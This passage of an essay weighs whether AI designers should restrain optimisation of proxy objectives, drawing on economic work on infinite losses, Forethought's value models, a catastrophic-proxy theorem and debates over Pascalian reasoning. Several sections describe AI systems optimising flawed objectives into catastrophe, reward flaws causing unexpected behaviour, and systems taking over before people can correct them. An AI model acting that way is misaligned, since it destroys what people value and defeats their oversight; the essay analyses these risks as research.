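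Economists describe scales like these three by a single number, **relative risk aversion**, which is 0 for *V*, 1 for ln *V* and 2 for −1/*V*. At 1 or above, the scale has no lower limit. Gollier (2017), in *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability*, kept this number separate from the elasticity of substitution. He used the elasticity to combine natural and manufactured goods into one total, then applied relative risk aversion to that total. In a model like his, using up one good produces an infinite loss only if the elasticity is 1 or below *and* relative risk aversion is 1 or above. Someone who has argued convincingly that a value is essential has established the first condition but still has to argue for the second.

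That second argument would be hard to make. On a scale with no lower limit, no ordinary gain can justify any risk of complete loss, however small. Yet people who cross a road to buy coffee accept a slight risk of losing everything they have. The end of civilisation may well deserve a much steeper scale than one person's death, but it's much less plausible that even a one in 10 quadrillion chance of it would be too great a risk to accept for the sake of a better world.

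### Failure with a limit on the loss

The scale matters to Theorem 2 as well, because compactness is incompatible with a lower limit on utility. If no state can be worse than some level, then the set of feasible states at or above that level includes every feasible state. Ignoring the floors, that set extends to infinity, since lowering an attribute never makes a feasible state infeasible, and so it isn't compact. Neth considers this a serious defect in the condition, since optimising a proxy objective can surely go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

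To demonstrate this, he squeezes the sum of happiness and beauty onto a scale between 0 and 1. Compactness fails, but the best world still has about 3.32 units of each feature, and a system that maximises happiness still moves to the corner where beauty is 0. He replaces compactness with two simpler conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every affordable state that is best overall, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
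- **Actual Balance.** At least one omitted feature is above its floor *now*, and any affordable state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present one.

Given Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that the final state isn't the best one available, and Actual Balance implies that it is worse than if the system had done nothing. Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a fair settlement would hardly leave those absent from the bargaining with nothing. He thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the current world is at least somewhat well-rounded.

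Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so both designers could accept it despite their different scales. It follows if a value is essential, the lowest possible level of that value is zero, and the world now has some of everything. A world without that value is worth 0 on one designer's scale and has no lower limit on the other's, so it is worse than the present on both. Actual Balance can also hold for replaceable values, as in Neth's example when the world starts with 3 units of each feature.

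These conditions establish that there is a loss but not how large it is. Moving from 3 units of each feature to the corner lowers the world's value by nearly a third on the original scale, but only from 0.998 to 0.986 on the squeezed scale. Any condition that depends only on the order of the states has this limitation, because stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the order unchanged.

Neth defines two measures of loss for cases where the scale is settled. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best available state and the one the system reaches, and *actual proxy loss* is the gap between the present state and the one the system reaches. In the unsqueezed example they are about 2.4 and 1.75. These amounts are finite, so they can be compared with others in the ordinary way. If finding out what people really value and pursuing that would use up less than 2.4 units of value, it is better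 to do so than to optimise the proxy objective.

The argument for restraint can take the same form. In the original example, restraint is the better choice at a credence of 30% even though the scale stops at 0. The loss doesn't have to be greater than everything at stake, and increasing the claimed loss can't make up for a low credence. A designer whose credence is 10% can therefore reject the argument, at least if losing a replaceable value would do no harm.

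This version is not fanatical, but it is less certain than a theorem. Neth's results concern where optimisation ends, and he acknowledges that they don't show how soon things start to go wrong. A system that people stop early or that never gets close to the maximum might do only good.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should give up today to guarantee their descendants one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now, and he reached an infinite answer. The answer depends on how poor the descendants might be, since an extra unit is worth more to someone who has very little. Weitzman measured that worth on the scales described by relative risk aversion.

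If economic growth follows a bell curve and its spread is known, the answer is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. When Weitzman allowed for error in the estimate, he got a similar curve with **fat tails**, on which the probability of an event shrinks relatively slowly as the event gets more extreme. For worse and worse collapses, the worth of an extra unit grew faster than the probability of the collapse shrank. The total was therefore infinite, and would remain so after any finite number of observations.

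Weitzman didn't think society should spend an infinite amount, so he set a floor on consumption to get a finite answer. He tied the floor to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. If relative risk aversion is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when this figure is 100 times a person's consumption, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. As the figure rises without limit, so does the amount worth giving up today, a result he named the **dismal theorem**.

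The same floors can be applied to the AI designers who use −1/*V*, which also has a relative risk aversion of 2. Their break-even credence is about 1 in 400 if the worst case leaves 1% of the best result, and about 1 in 4,000 if it leaves 0.1%. The decision could depend on the floor, a figure that nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman admitted that an economic analysis of climate change could end up "distressingly dependent" on such a figure.

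His argument didn't rely on a long shot. He estimated, in a calculation he called unbelievably crude, that there was about a 5% chance the planet would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance it would warm by more than 20°C. As with the designers, the difficulty was whether those probabilities would still matter once the loss had no limit.

### What the replies showed

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude many kinds of uncertainty. Weitzman replied the same year in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, and by 2011 he described himself as far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the dispute,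 sorted the objections by the assumption each one concerned, and found no fault with the mathematics.

Millner attributes to John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and to Larry Karp, the objection that the theorem is about the price of a very small transfer to the future. A starving person might give anything for a first mouthful of bread, but much less for the hundredth. Once people have guaranteed their descendants some consumption, the descendants' consumption in the worst case is no longer zero, and the best amount to set aside is finite.

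Millner replies that nobody can guarantee such a transfer, because climate policy reduces the risk of catastrophe without removing it. In his extended model, the expected loss can be infinite under every policy, in which case expected value gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Millner notes that a more refined method of comparison might still select a policy, but it could only select giving up all present consumption.

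Anyone who defends restraint by appealing to an unlimited loss faces a serious problem, because a restrained AI system might also destroy an essential value, perhaps one that its designers never thought of. If the scale has no lower limit and there is any chance that restraint destroys that value completely, then restraint and strong optimisation both have an infinite expected loss. Expected value then can't rank them, even if restraint is a thousand times safer. On a scale with a lower limit, the expected losses are finite, so the comparison fully reflects that difference in safety.

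Other critics doubted the fat tails. Millner uses a simple physical model to show that warming by any particular date may have an upper limit. But he thinks this limit keeps the expected loss finite only on the unrealistic assumption that people would still be consuming something at any temperature, even one at which blood boils. When relative risk aversion is 1 or more, any positive probability of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite, even without fat tails. The designers are in the same position because they give a definite credence to a case in which nothing is left.

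The objection Millner found convincing was to Weitzman's scale. According to Millner, Pindyck (2011) limited how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth to the very poor, and found that a fat-tailed distribution could then be preferable to a thin-tailed one. Millner proposes a smooth scale that resembles Weitzman's at ordinary levels of consumption but stays finite at zero. He also cites Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that if utility has limits and one policy is better than another, changing the outcomes of sufficiently rare events can't reverse the ranking.

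Weitzman anticipated this kind of solution and disliked it. Millner quotes him as saying that a limit on utility only replaces infinity with "an arbitrarily large but finite number". He had a point, because the probability in Chichilnisky's theorem can be minute if the limit is very low. If a design team stops *L* at 1,000,000, its scale has a limit, but hardly any evidence could change its advice. Millner answers that reasonable settings of his scale give moderate results. In one of his examples, though, the price of a guaranteed future unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as the setting that controls the limit goes from 0.001 to 1, and changes little above 1.

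Limits on each person's scale may not be enough either. Millner imagines a population in which everyone regards the worst outcome as finitely bad, but some regard it as far worse than others do. If their estimates grow faster than the number of people who hold them shrinks, the population's total loss is infinite. An AI system that serves many people could face the same problem if it added up their losses this way, and a tiny minority could then determine its design.

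The dispute established that the infinite loss comes from the choice of scale as well as from the facts about climate, and that putting a lower limit on the scale removes it. It didn't establish where that limit should be. Nordhaus had also asked what people actually pay to avoid catastrophes. Millner reports that Nordhaus's calculations about killer asteroids suggested a fairly modest sum, and so a less cautious scale than Weitzman's. But Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for deciding when it is appropriate to weigh costs against benefits. Supporters of restraint are in a similar position and have to defend their limit by argument.

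### Not knowing how replaceable a value is

Weitzman studied uncertainty about how much people would have in the future. Gollier (2019) studied uncertainty about whether one good can substitute for another, which is closer to what AI designers face. His paper is about natural capital, such as forests and clean water, whose services may or may not turn out to be replaceable. He recalls that France planted oaks in the late seventeenth century to build warships two centuries later, not knowing that steel would replace oak.

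Suppose consumption grows tenfold in a century while a forest stays the same size. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the forest's services become 10 times as valuable. Now suppose people think it equally likely that the services are perfectly replaceable, so that their value stays the same, or hard to replace, so that it grows a hundredfold. On average, their value grows about fiftyfold, so in this example the uncertainty alone makes them about five times as valuable. Gollier proved that in his model more uncertainty of this kind always raises the value of natural capital, even when economic growth is also uncertain.

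Gollier's model can also give a small addition to natural capital infinite value. This happens if beliefs about the inverse of the elasticity follow a bell curve and the addition will still be providing services beyond a certain date, which is only 64 years away in one realistic calibration. The value becomes infinite because a bell curve never completely rules out any degree of difficulty in replacing nature. When Gollier restricts the possibilities to a limited range, the discount rate for those services stays finite however far ahead he looks.

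On a scale with a limit, uncertainty about substitution can either strengthen or weaken the case for restraint. In the example with two units of resources, strong optimisation leaves 0.84 of the value if the elasticity is 5. A 20% chance that the omitted value is essential and an 80% chance that it is perfectly replaceable have the same average, in Gollier's terms, but leave slightly less, 0.8 on average. If the elasticity is 4/3, strong optimisation leaves only 0.125. A 75% chance that the value is essential and a 25% chance that it is perfectly replaceable again have the same average, but leave 0.25 on average. Uncertainty makes strong optimisation look better in this second case because there is some chance that the system destroys nothing that matters.

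## How likely it is that an essential value has been left out

The designers who preferred restraint at a credence of 30% were certain that the proxy objective omitted something people care about, that the system was powerful enough to use it up, and that nobody would step in before it was gone. They were unsure only whether the omitted value was essential. Real designers would be unsure about all four claims, and strong optimisation ends in disaster only if all four are true.

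### Multiplying the doubts

Suppose some designers think there is a probability of 0.5 that the objective omits a value. If it does, they give a probability of 0.3 that the value is essential. If it is essential, they give 0.3 that the system can remove nearly all of it, and if the system can, 0.3 that nobody corrects the mistake in time. The probability of disaster is then

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0135,

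or about 1.4%. These figures are only illustrative, so the table adds a less worried team and a more worried one.

| | Less worried | Middle | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective omits a value | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The omitted value is essential | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The system can remove it | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Nobody corrects the mistake in time | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability of disaster | 0.03% | 1.35% | 23% |

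Only the more worried team's credence is above the original example's break-even point of 20%. For the middle team, strong optimisation has an expected value of 0.9865, compared with 0.8 for restraint. Restraint would be better for them only if it gave up less than 1.35% of the best result, or if the bad outcome were about 14 units below zero.

But 1.35% is far too high to be Pascalian. It is about half the chance of throwing a double six, and 13,500 times the one in a million that Gregory Lewis thought too large to compare with Pascal's wager. If the four probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 0.03 for their product to be one in a million. So a supporter of restraint who claims a moderate credence may have badly misjudged the probability without reasoning like Pascal.

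Multiplying the figures works only if each one takes the earlier ones as given. The people who forgot to mention a value may be the same people who fail to notice it disappearing, in which case 0.3 is too low for the chance that nobody corrects the mistake. At 0.6, the middle team's product doubles to 2.7%. But 0.3 could also be too high. The student needed fruit to prevent scurvy, and bleeding gums are hard to ignore. If losing an essential value usually hurts, people will correct those mistakes sooner than other mistakes.

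An objective may also put several values at risk. If there were ten, each with an independent 1.35% chance of disaster, the chance of losing at least one would be about 13%. That figure is probably too high, because the chances aren't independent. The same engineers watch over all ten values, and a system too weak to remove one of them may be too weak to remove the others.

### What people fail to mention

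The probability of an omission is the easiest of the four figures to defend. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid a moral catastrophe, in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. The wrong was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. A Roman senator writing the objective for a powerful machine would probably have left out the freedom of slaves.

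The essay suggests that we could be making comparable mistakes. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are free to live as they like on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Even this future could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice. They might mistreat digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or fill the world with nearly identical lives when variety matters. Forethought adds that people could engineer their own and their children's preferences to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances, which would make correction less likely because nobody would complain.

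Many societies eventually abolished slavery, which is somewhat reassuring. But abolition took a very long time, and a machine might destroy something whose value was overlooked much faster.

The essay also lists moral outlooks on which today's world is deeply flawed, including religious, conservative, environmentalist and socialist ones. They can't all be right, so there are fewer real omissions than complaints. A serious flaw also doesn't have to involve an essential value. For example, a society can treat some of its members terribly and still contain a great deal that is worth having.

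### Do people treat any value as essential?

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 77% of the philosophers who answered the question would refuse to enter such a machine, or leaned that way, and 13% would enter. An AI system told to maximise pleasant experience might well build one, and most of these philosophers apparently think the machine would leave out something that matters.

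But a refusal only shows that someone prefers an ordinary life to life in the machine. A person who valued life in the machine at 0.7 and an ordinary life at 0.8 would refuse, and so would a person who thought life in the machine was worthless. The argument for restraint depends on the difference between these two views, which the survey didn't measure.

PhilPapers also asked what makes a life go well. Of those who answered, about 53% favoured an objective list, the view that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. About 19% favoured getting what one wants, and 13% favoured pleasant experience alone. The last group should think that an objective to maximise pleasure omits very little. Those who favour a list should expect that objective to omit a lot, but they needn't think that any item on the list is essential, because more of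 one good can make up for less of another.

In the same survey, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. If some are conscious, an objective that ignores their welfare could leave out a very large amount of value. These percentages are shares of philosophers, so they can't simply be treated as credences. Only about 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and philosophers as a group can be wrong.

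Economists treat a good as essential if its elasticity of substitution is 1 or below. They can estimate the elasticity between environmental and market goods by asking people how much they would pay for a little more of an environmental good and seeing how the answer changes with income. These estimates are closer to what the designers need, because they measure how well one good replaces another. But they come from small changes near what people have now, and what someone would pay for one more park reveals little about how bad it would be to lose the last one. To estimate that loss, economists have to assume that the elasticity stays the same as the good runs out, when it may well fall. An estimate well above 1 is therefore weaker evidence against essential values than it looks. The estimates also cover goods such as forests and clean water, which are only some of the things an AI system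 might sacrifice.

Psychologists study a closer match, called protected values, which people say they would not trade for any amount of anything else. Someone who says that no sum of money could justify felling an ancient forest may consider the forest essential, or may object to selling it rather than to losing it, as many people would refuse to sell a vote that they don't bother to cast. The same person may oppose a small tax that would protect the forest from fire. People can refuse a trade in a survey without giving anything up, so their refusal is weak evidence that the world would be nearly worthless without the thing they refuse to trade.

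This evidence doesn't rule out a probability of 0.3 that an omitted value is essential, but it gives little reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.1. Most of these philosophers value something besides pleasure, but a person can believe in many values and still think each is replaceable.

### Value as a product

Forethought also offers a mathematical model in which every value is essential. In this model, the value of the future is the product of *N* factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One very low factor is enough to make the product very low. For example, if four factors are 1 and a fifth is 0.01, their average is about 0.8, but their product is 0.01.

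Each factor has a mean of ½, so the product of *N* independent factors has a mean of 2^−*N*. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, whereas one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as that one. If the model is right, a good future has to do well on nearly every factor, and an AI system that sacrifices any one of them loses almost all the value.

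However, the model assumes what supporters of restraint need to show. Multiplying the factors gives them an elasticity of substitution of 1, which makes each of them essential by definition. If value were instead the average of the five factors, its mean would be 0.5, and losing one factor completely would never reduce value by more than a fifth of the maximum. We can use the model to work out what follows if values combine by multiplication, but not to find out whether they do.

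The mean also depends on the factors being independent, which is doubtful. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely than most to handle other moral questions well. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the mean of the product rises from 1/32 to 1/6, and the chance of a future worth more than 0.5 rises from less than 0.1% to about 13%. Forethought calls the factors only "relatively independent", so the actual figures may lie between these two cases.

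Another problem is that no factor can go below 0, so no future can score lower than extinction, though a future full of suffering surely could be worse. Allowing negative factors doesn't solve this, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, and a future that was terrible in two ways could score as good. Anyone worried about such futures needs a different formula, perhaps one that adds up the bad things separately.

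The choice of scale also matters. Taking the fifth root of every value leaves the ranking of futures unchanged but raises the mean value from 0.03 to 0.40. Forethought fixes its scale by defining amounts of value in terms of the gambles worth taking between the best futures and extinction. On that scale, a future that scores 0.9 on all five factors is worth 0.59, so it would be slightly better to swap it for a 60% chance of a perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction. Forethought concedes that its conclusion is not intuitively obvious when value is defined this way. Readers who would turn down that gamble have a reason to reject the scale, even if they agree that all five factors are essential.

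### Does a small error ruin everything?

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* claims more than that some values are essential. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. His examples, though, are of minds that completely lack something, such as boredom, which is how a handwritten description of human values might fail.

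A system that learns from examples tends to make different mistakes from one that relies on a written description. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a program trained on millions of photographs to generate faces is unlikely to leave them out. Its faces may be slightly off and still look like faces. If AI systems learn human values in a similar way, a small error might still lead to a future that we would think wonderful, though not the best possible.

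This is a good reason to think it less likely that an objective omits something important. It is less reassuring when the objective is strongly optimised. When researchers search for the image that makes a recognition program respond most strongly, they often get a pattern of visual noise instead of an especially typical cat or dog. The program does well on ordinary pictures because they resemble the ones it learned from, but badly on the strange ones that an unrestricted search finds. Two things that look alike to people may also be represented very differently in a machine, so it isn't obvious what counts as a small error.

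Sceptics about fragility also doubt that a flawed system would get the chance to ruin everything. It might if it suddenly took over the world and kept the same goals for ever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify them and build new ones, and the outcome depends on whether people correct flaws as fast as the systems' influence grows. Societies already contain companies and officials whose aims differ from everybody else's, and laws and public pressure keep most of them in check. These checks may not work on a system more powerful than all the institutions around it.

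A defender of the thesis can accept much of this. Fragility is how much the outcome changes when the goal changes slightly. It depends on the kind of error and on how strongly the system pursues the goal, but not on whether anyone would correct the error. Designers who think that people will correct mistakes should therefore lower the last of the four probabilities they multiply. If they also lower the probability that an omitted value is essential for the same reason, they count that reason twice.

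Language models provide a more recent argument for lower figures. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and their answers to everyday questions about what people value are about as sensible as most people's. Designers can use such a model to judge another system's behaviour, instead of a crude measure such as a count of clicks. A model that has learned from so much writing is unlikely to miss an essential value. If this reduces the probability of an omission from 0.5 to 0.1, the middle team's probability of disaster falls to 0.27%.

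But a system can know what people value without pursuing it, just as a flatmate can know all about scurvy and still shop only for calories, so designers also have to get the system to pursue those values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) cites many documented cases in which a flaw in a system's reward led to behaviour its designers didn't expect, including work from 2025 in which an aligned model was supervising the system. A model that learns from people also can't easily learn what people haven't worked out. It will know that people need vitamin C and want friends, but it may have little information about the welfare of digital minds. Learning from human writing therefore protects familiar values better than the unfamiliar ones that designers are most likely to overlook.

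### A catastrophic proxy always exists

Cross and colleagues also proved a result about systems that share human values almost perfectly. In their continuous model, a state of the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Human values give each state a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with similar scores for nearby states, and the system has its own scores.

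Before deployment, researchers test the system on states drawn at random. It passes if the probability that its score differs from the human score by more than a tolerance α is less than β. The theorem is that however small the researchers make α and β, as long as both are above zero, some set of scores passes the test but is **catastrophic**, meaning that the expected human score falls to the lowest possible level as the system's power to optimise grows without limit.

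The proof starts with the human scores and adds a spike that raises the system's score to 1 at the state people consider worst. The spike is so narrow that the test will almost never land on it. After a few further adjustments, the system gives that state its highest score.

Suppose the spike covers a millionth of all possible states. A test of 1,000 random states would miss it 99.9% of the time. But a system that examined ten million random states and chose the one it scored highest would almost certainly find the spike and choose a state in it. So even if the test is reassuring about a weak system, it can be nearly useless for judging a strong one that searches far more states.

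Something similar happens when the number of states is finite. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People give 0.9 to the setting that sends both trains straight on and 0 to the one that makes them crash. If the system gives the other three settings the same scores as people do but gives the crash a 1, it will choose the crash. When people regard no state as perfect, one disagreement of this kind is always enough. When some states are perfect, it takes more errors. If 10 out of 100 states are perfect and people give at least three different scores overall, the system has to be wrong about at least 11 of the 100 to be catastrophic.

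In another of the paper's models, the objective omits nothing. The objective of a restaurant's AI system rises with both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. The system may still give up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible, because its objective weighs the two differently from the owner. So strong optimisation can do great harm even when no value is left out, and the middle team's 1.35% doesn't include that risk.

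None of these results provides a probability. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. They add that the one in their proof isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with human values when the test is strict. To calculate how likely a catastrophic proxy is, they would need to know which scores training tends to produce. They suggest assuming that training favours simple ones, but the answer then depends heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

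An argument for restraint that relied on existence alone would therefore be open to the insensitivity charge. The theorem holds whether β is one in ten or one in a trillion. Even if researchers improved their tests for decades, a catastrophic proxy could still pass them. If that possibility were enough to justify restraint, no improvement in testing could make restraint unnecessary. Similarly, nobody could rule out that Bostrom's mugger had magic powers.

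The many-gods objection also has a counterpart here. Suppose the spike goes on the state that people consider *best*. The system then occasionally disagrees with them about other states, passes the same test, and steers the world to the best possible result. Such proxies also exist at every level of error. Whether designers should fear the test's failures depends on which kind of proxy training is more likely to produce, and the theorem doesn't settle that. Cross and colleagues end by hoping for techniques that prevent a valueless future "however small" the possibility. That hope is reasonable, but a design team that has to give something up for such a technique needs to know roughly how likely that future is.

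### Are the figures just guesses?

A critic may reply that the table is no better than the theorem, because multiplying four guesses just gives another guess. Some people who call arguments about AI risk Pascalian seem to mean this. They object to using an estimate with no track record to justify changing laws or redesigning technology, even if they don't think the probability is tiny.

One answer is that ignoring the probability is also a guess about it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that philosophers who confidently dismiss the risk from AI either are sure that it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't, and that both positions are unreasonable. Similarly, if the designers in the original example choose strong optimisation because nobody knows the probability of disaster, they are acting as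 if it were below 20%.

This answer gives a reason to take the question seriously, but ignorance doesn't justify a credence of 30%. A supporter who says that high stakes make *any* uncertainty a sufficient reason for restraint is no longer relying on the figures at all, and again faces the insensitivity charge.

Guesses can still be useful if designers state them as a range. If a restrained design would fully protect the omitted value, it is worth having whenever the share of the gain it gives up is smaller than the probability of disaster. A precaution that gives up 0.01% of the gain is worthwhile for all three teams in the table, and one that gives up 30% is worthwhile for none. Whether a precaution that gives up 5% is worthwhile depends on which team's estimate is right, so they would have to find out more.

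Being unsure which team is right tends to favour caution. Someone who thought all three equally likely to be right would put the overall probability of disaster at about 8%, six times the middle team's figure. Nearly all of that 8% comes from the more worried team. This isn't fanatical, since the person gives that team's figures a one-in-three chance of being right, but it makes whether those figures are reasonable the most important thing to check.

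How people divide up the question can also bias the answer. They tend to give each extra condition for disaster a probability below 1, so a long list of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. But correction also has conditions, since people have to notice the mistake, agree that it is one, and be able to stop the system. If each of these has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, correction succeeds only about half the time, and its probability of failure should be about 0.49 instead of 0.3. Designers can test some of this in advance, for instance by planting mistakes in weaker systems and timing how long other people take to find and fix them.

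### Whose choice makes the difference?

The probability that matters is the probability that your action changes the outcome, so even a well-supported probability of disaster may be the wrong number to use. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, makes this point about p(doom), a common shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you would be foolish to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin.

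The designers' table of outcomes hides this problem, since restraint yields 0.8 even if the omitted value is essential. Suppose instead that a restrained design saves an essential value only with probability *q*, and that otherwise nothing is left. Let *p* be the probability of disaster under strong optimisation. Restraint then has an expected value of 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.8*pq*, and the break-even probability is

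*p* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*).

If restraint always works, the required credence is the same 20% as before. If it works half the time, the required credence rises to 33%, so 30% is no longer enough. If it works one time in ten, the required credence is 71%. Designers who can't say what their restrained system would do about a value they have never thought of should probably not assume that *q* is close to 1.

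Thornley himself doesn't think work on AI safety is Pascalian. He says his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI laboratories, and so have a reasonable chance of influencing someone who matters. This is fairly weak support, because having a distant connection to a president is very different from being able to change the president's mind.

The replies to his post contain better arguments. One is that the question is often what a government or society should do, and a society's chance of preventing a catastrophe is far greater than an individual's. Another is that small contributions add up. If 1,000 people each reduce the risk by 50 in a million, together they reduce it by 5 percentage points. It would be odd to dismiss each contribution as Pascalian and still regret losing the 5 points. A less welcome reply is that people who try to prevent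 a catastrophe may cause one, so the chance that they cause it has to be subtracted from the chance that they prevent it. Restraint has the same problem if it might sacrifice something essential.

A company designing its own system is in a much stronger position than the person in the alley, because it decides how the system works. But it may doubt that its decision matters if a rival is about to release a strong optimiser. Suppose its design affects the outcome only one time in ten. If restraint also gives up the fifth of the gain only in those cases, the benefit and the loss both shrink to a tenth, and the break-even probability is still 20%. If the company gives up that fifth whatever its rivals do, but saves the essential value only one time in ten, the break-even probability rises to 71%. Such a company has much more reason to seek an agreement with its rivals than to practise restraint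 alone.

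## Comparing the stakes when accounts of value disagree

Scientists can test whether people need vitamin C, but they can't test whether a world without beauty would be nearly worthless. Two people could agree on every fact about such a world and still disagree about how good it was. So when designers think there is a 30% chance that an omitted value is essential, part of their doubt may be about which account of value, or theory of what makes one outcome better than another, is right.

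An example from Forethought shows that freedom from suffering can be close to essential on one account of value and replaceable on another, even when the facts are the same. Suppose a civilisation occupies 10²² stars and everything in it is good except for the suffering around one star. Suppose also that the value of good things and the badness of bad things have matching upper limits, and that one star's worth of either gets more than halfway to its limit. If we apply the limits separately and then add the results, the suffering cancels over half of the best possible value, and no number of extra happy stars can make up for it. If we subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the limit, the suffering makes almost no difference.

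### No common unit

Suppose the designers divide their credence between two accounts of value, a *replaceable account* and an *essential account*. Both give restraint a value of 0.8, but strong optimisation gets 1 on the replaceable account and 0 on the essential account. The earlier calculations assumed that a unit of value means the same on both, but neither account implies this. We could multiply every figure on the essential account by 10 without changing how it ranks any outcomes or gambles.

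Expected values would change, though. If *k* is the multiplier and *p* is the credence in the essential account, restraint has the higher expected value when *p* × 0.8*k* is more than (1 − *p*) × 0.2, which means

*k* > (1 − *p*) / (4*p*).

At a credence of 30%, any multiplier *k* above about 0.58 is enough to favor restraint. The threshold rises to about 25 at a credence of 1%, and to about 2,500 at one in 10,000. Increasing *k* has the same effect as increasing the loss, so a supporter of restraint who has promised not to exaggerate the loss can still get the result they want by choosing a scale that makes *k* large.

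It is hard to find a natural unit that rival accounts of value share. One candidate is a life saved, since utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, both imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) show in *Moral Uncertainty* that the exchange rate between the two theories would then depend on whose life is saved. If a drug gives a 16-year-old nine more years, a utilitarian counts this as 9. A prioritarian who takes the square root of a person's total years counts it as √25 − √16, or 1, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If the drug gives a 64-year-old nine more years, the prioritarian figure is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

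The choice of unit can also decide in advance which view wins. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If we assume that the stakes are equal on both views in a world with one inhabitant, then far more is at stake on the total view in a world of billions, and it nearly always wins. If we assume instead that the stakes are equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view nearly always wins.

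### Three accounts and two policies

Philosophers call a rule for putting the stakes of rival accounts on one scale a **normalisation**. Forethought compares several of them, using an imaginary person who has a credence of one third in each of these accounts:

| Account | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Upper and lower limits | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
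| Upper limit only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, is nearly as good as possible on the two accounts with an upper limit, but on the unbounded account it is worth almost nothing compared with a future that fills billions of galaxies. Its average value across the three accounts is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so a 54% chance of the best future and a 46% chance of extinction would be slightly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

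That average depends on having written 0 for extinction and 1 for the best future in every row, which is already a normalisation. It makes the gap between those two outcomes equally large on every account. Forethought considers three main alternatives:

- **Range normalisation** usually makes the gap between the worst and best futures equal.
- **Variance normalisation** starts with a probability for each outcome and rescales the accounts until their values are equally spread out, as measured by the standard deviation.
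- **Pairwise comparison** looks for something that two accounts seem to agree about. The unbounded account and the one with only an upper limit both treat badness as unlimited, so −1 on the first should match −10,000 on the other. That multiplies every figure on the unbounded account by 10,000. The two accounts with an upper limit seem to agree about good outcomes, so their figures stay as they are.

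The person now has to choose between two policies.

| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused policy | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused policy | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The next table gives each policy's average value, calculated from the figures above with extinction set at 0. Each row has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

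| Normalisation | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

In the top row, a 10% chance of the worst future counts as a loss of 1,000 units on the account with only an upper limit, which outweighs everything else. That account would determine the choice even at a credence of about 1 in 5,000, if the other two accounts shared the remaining credence equally. In the bottom row, the unbounded account determines the choice at any credence above about 8%. Only the scale differs between the rows, not the person's credences or evidence.

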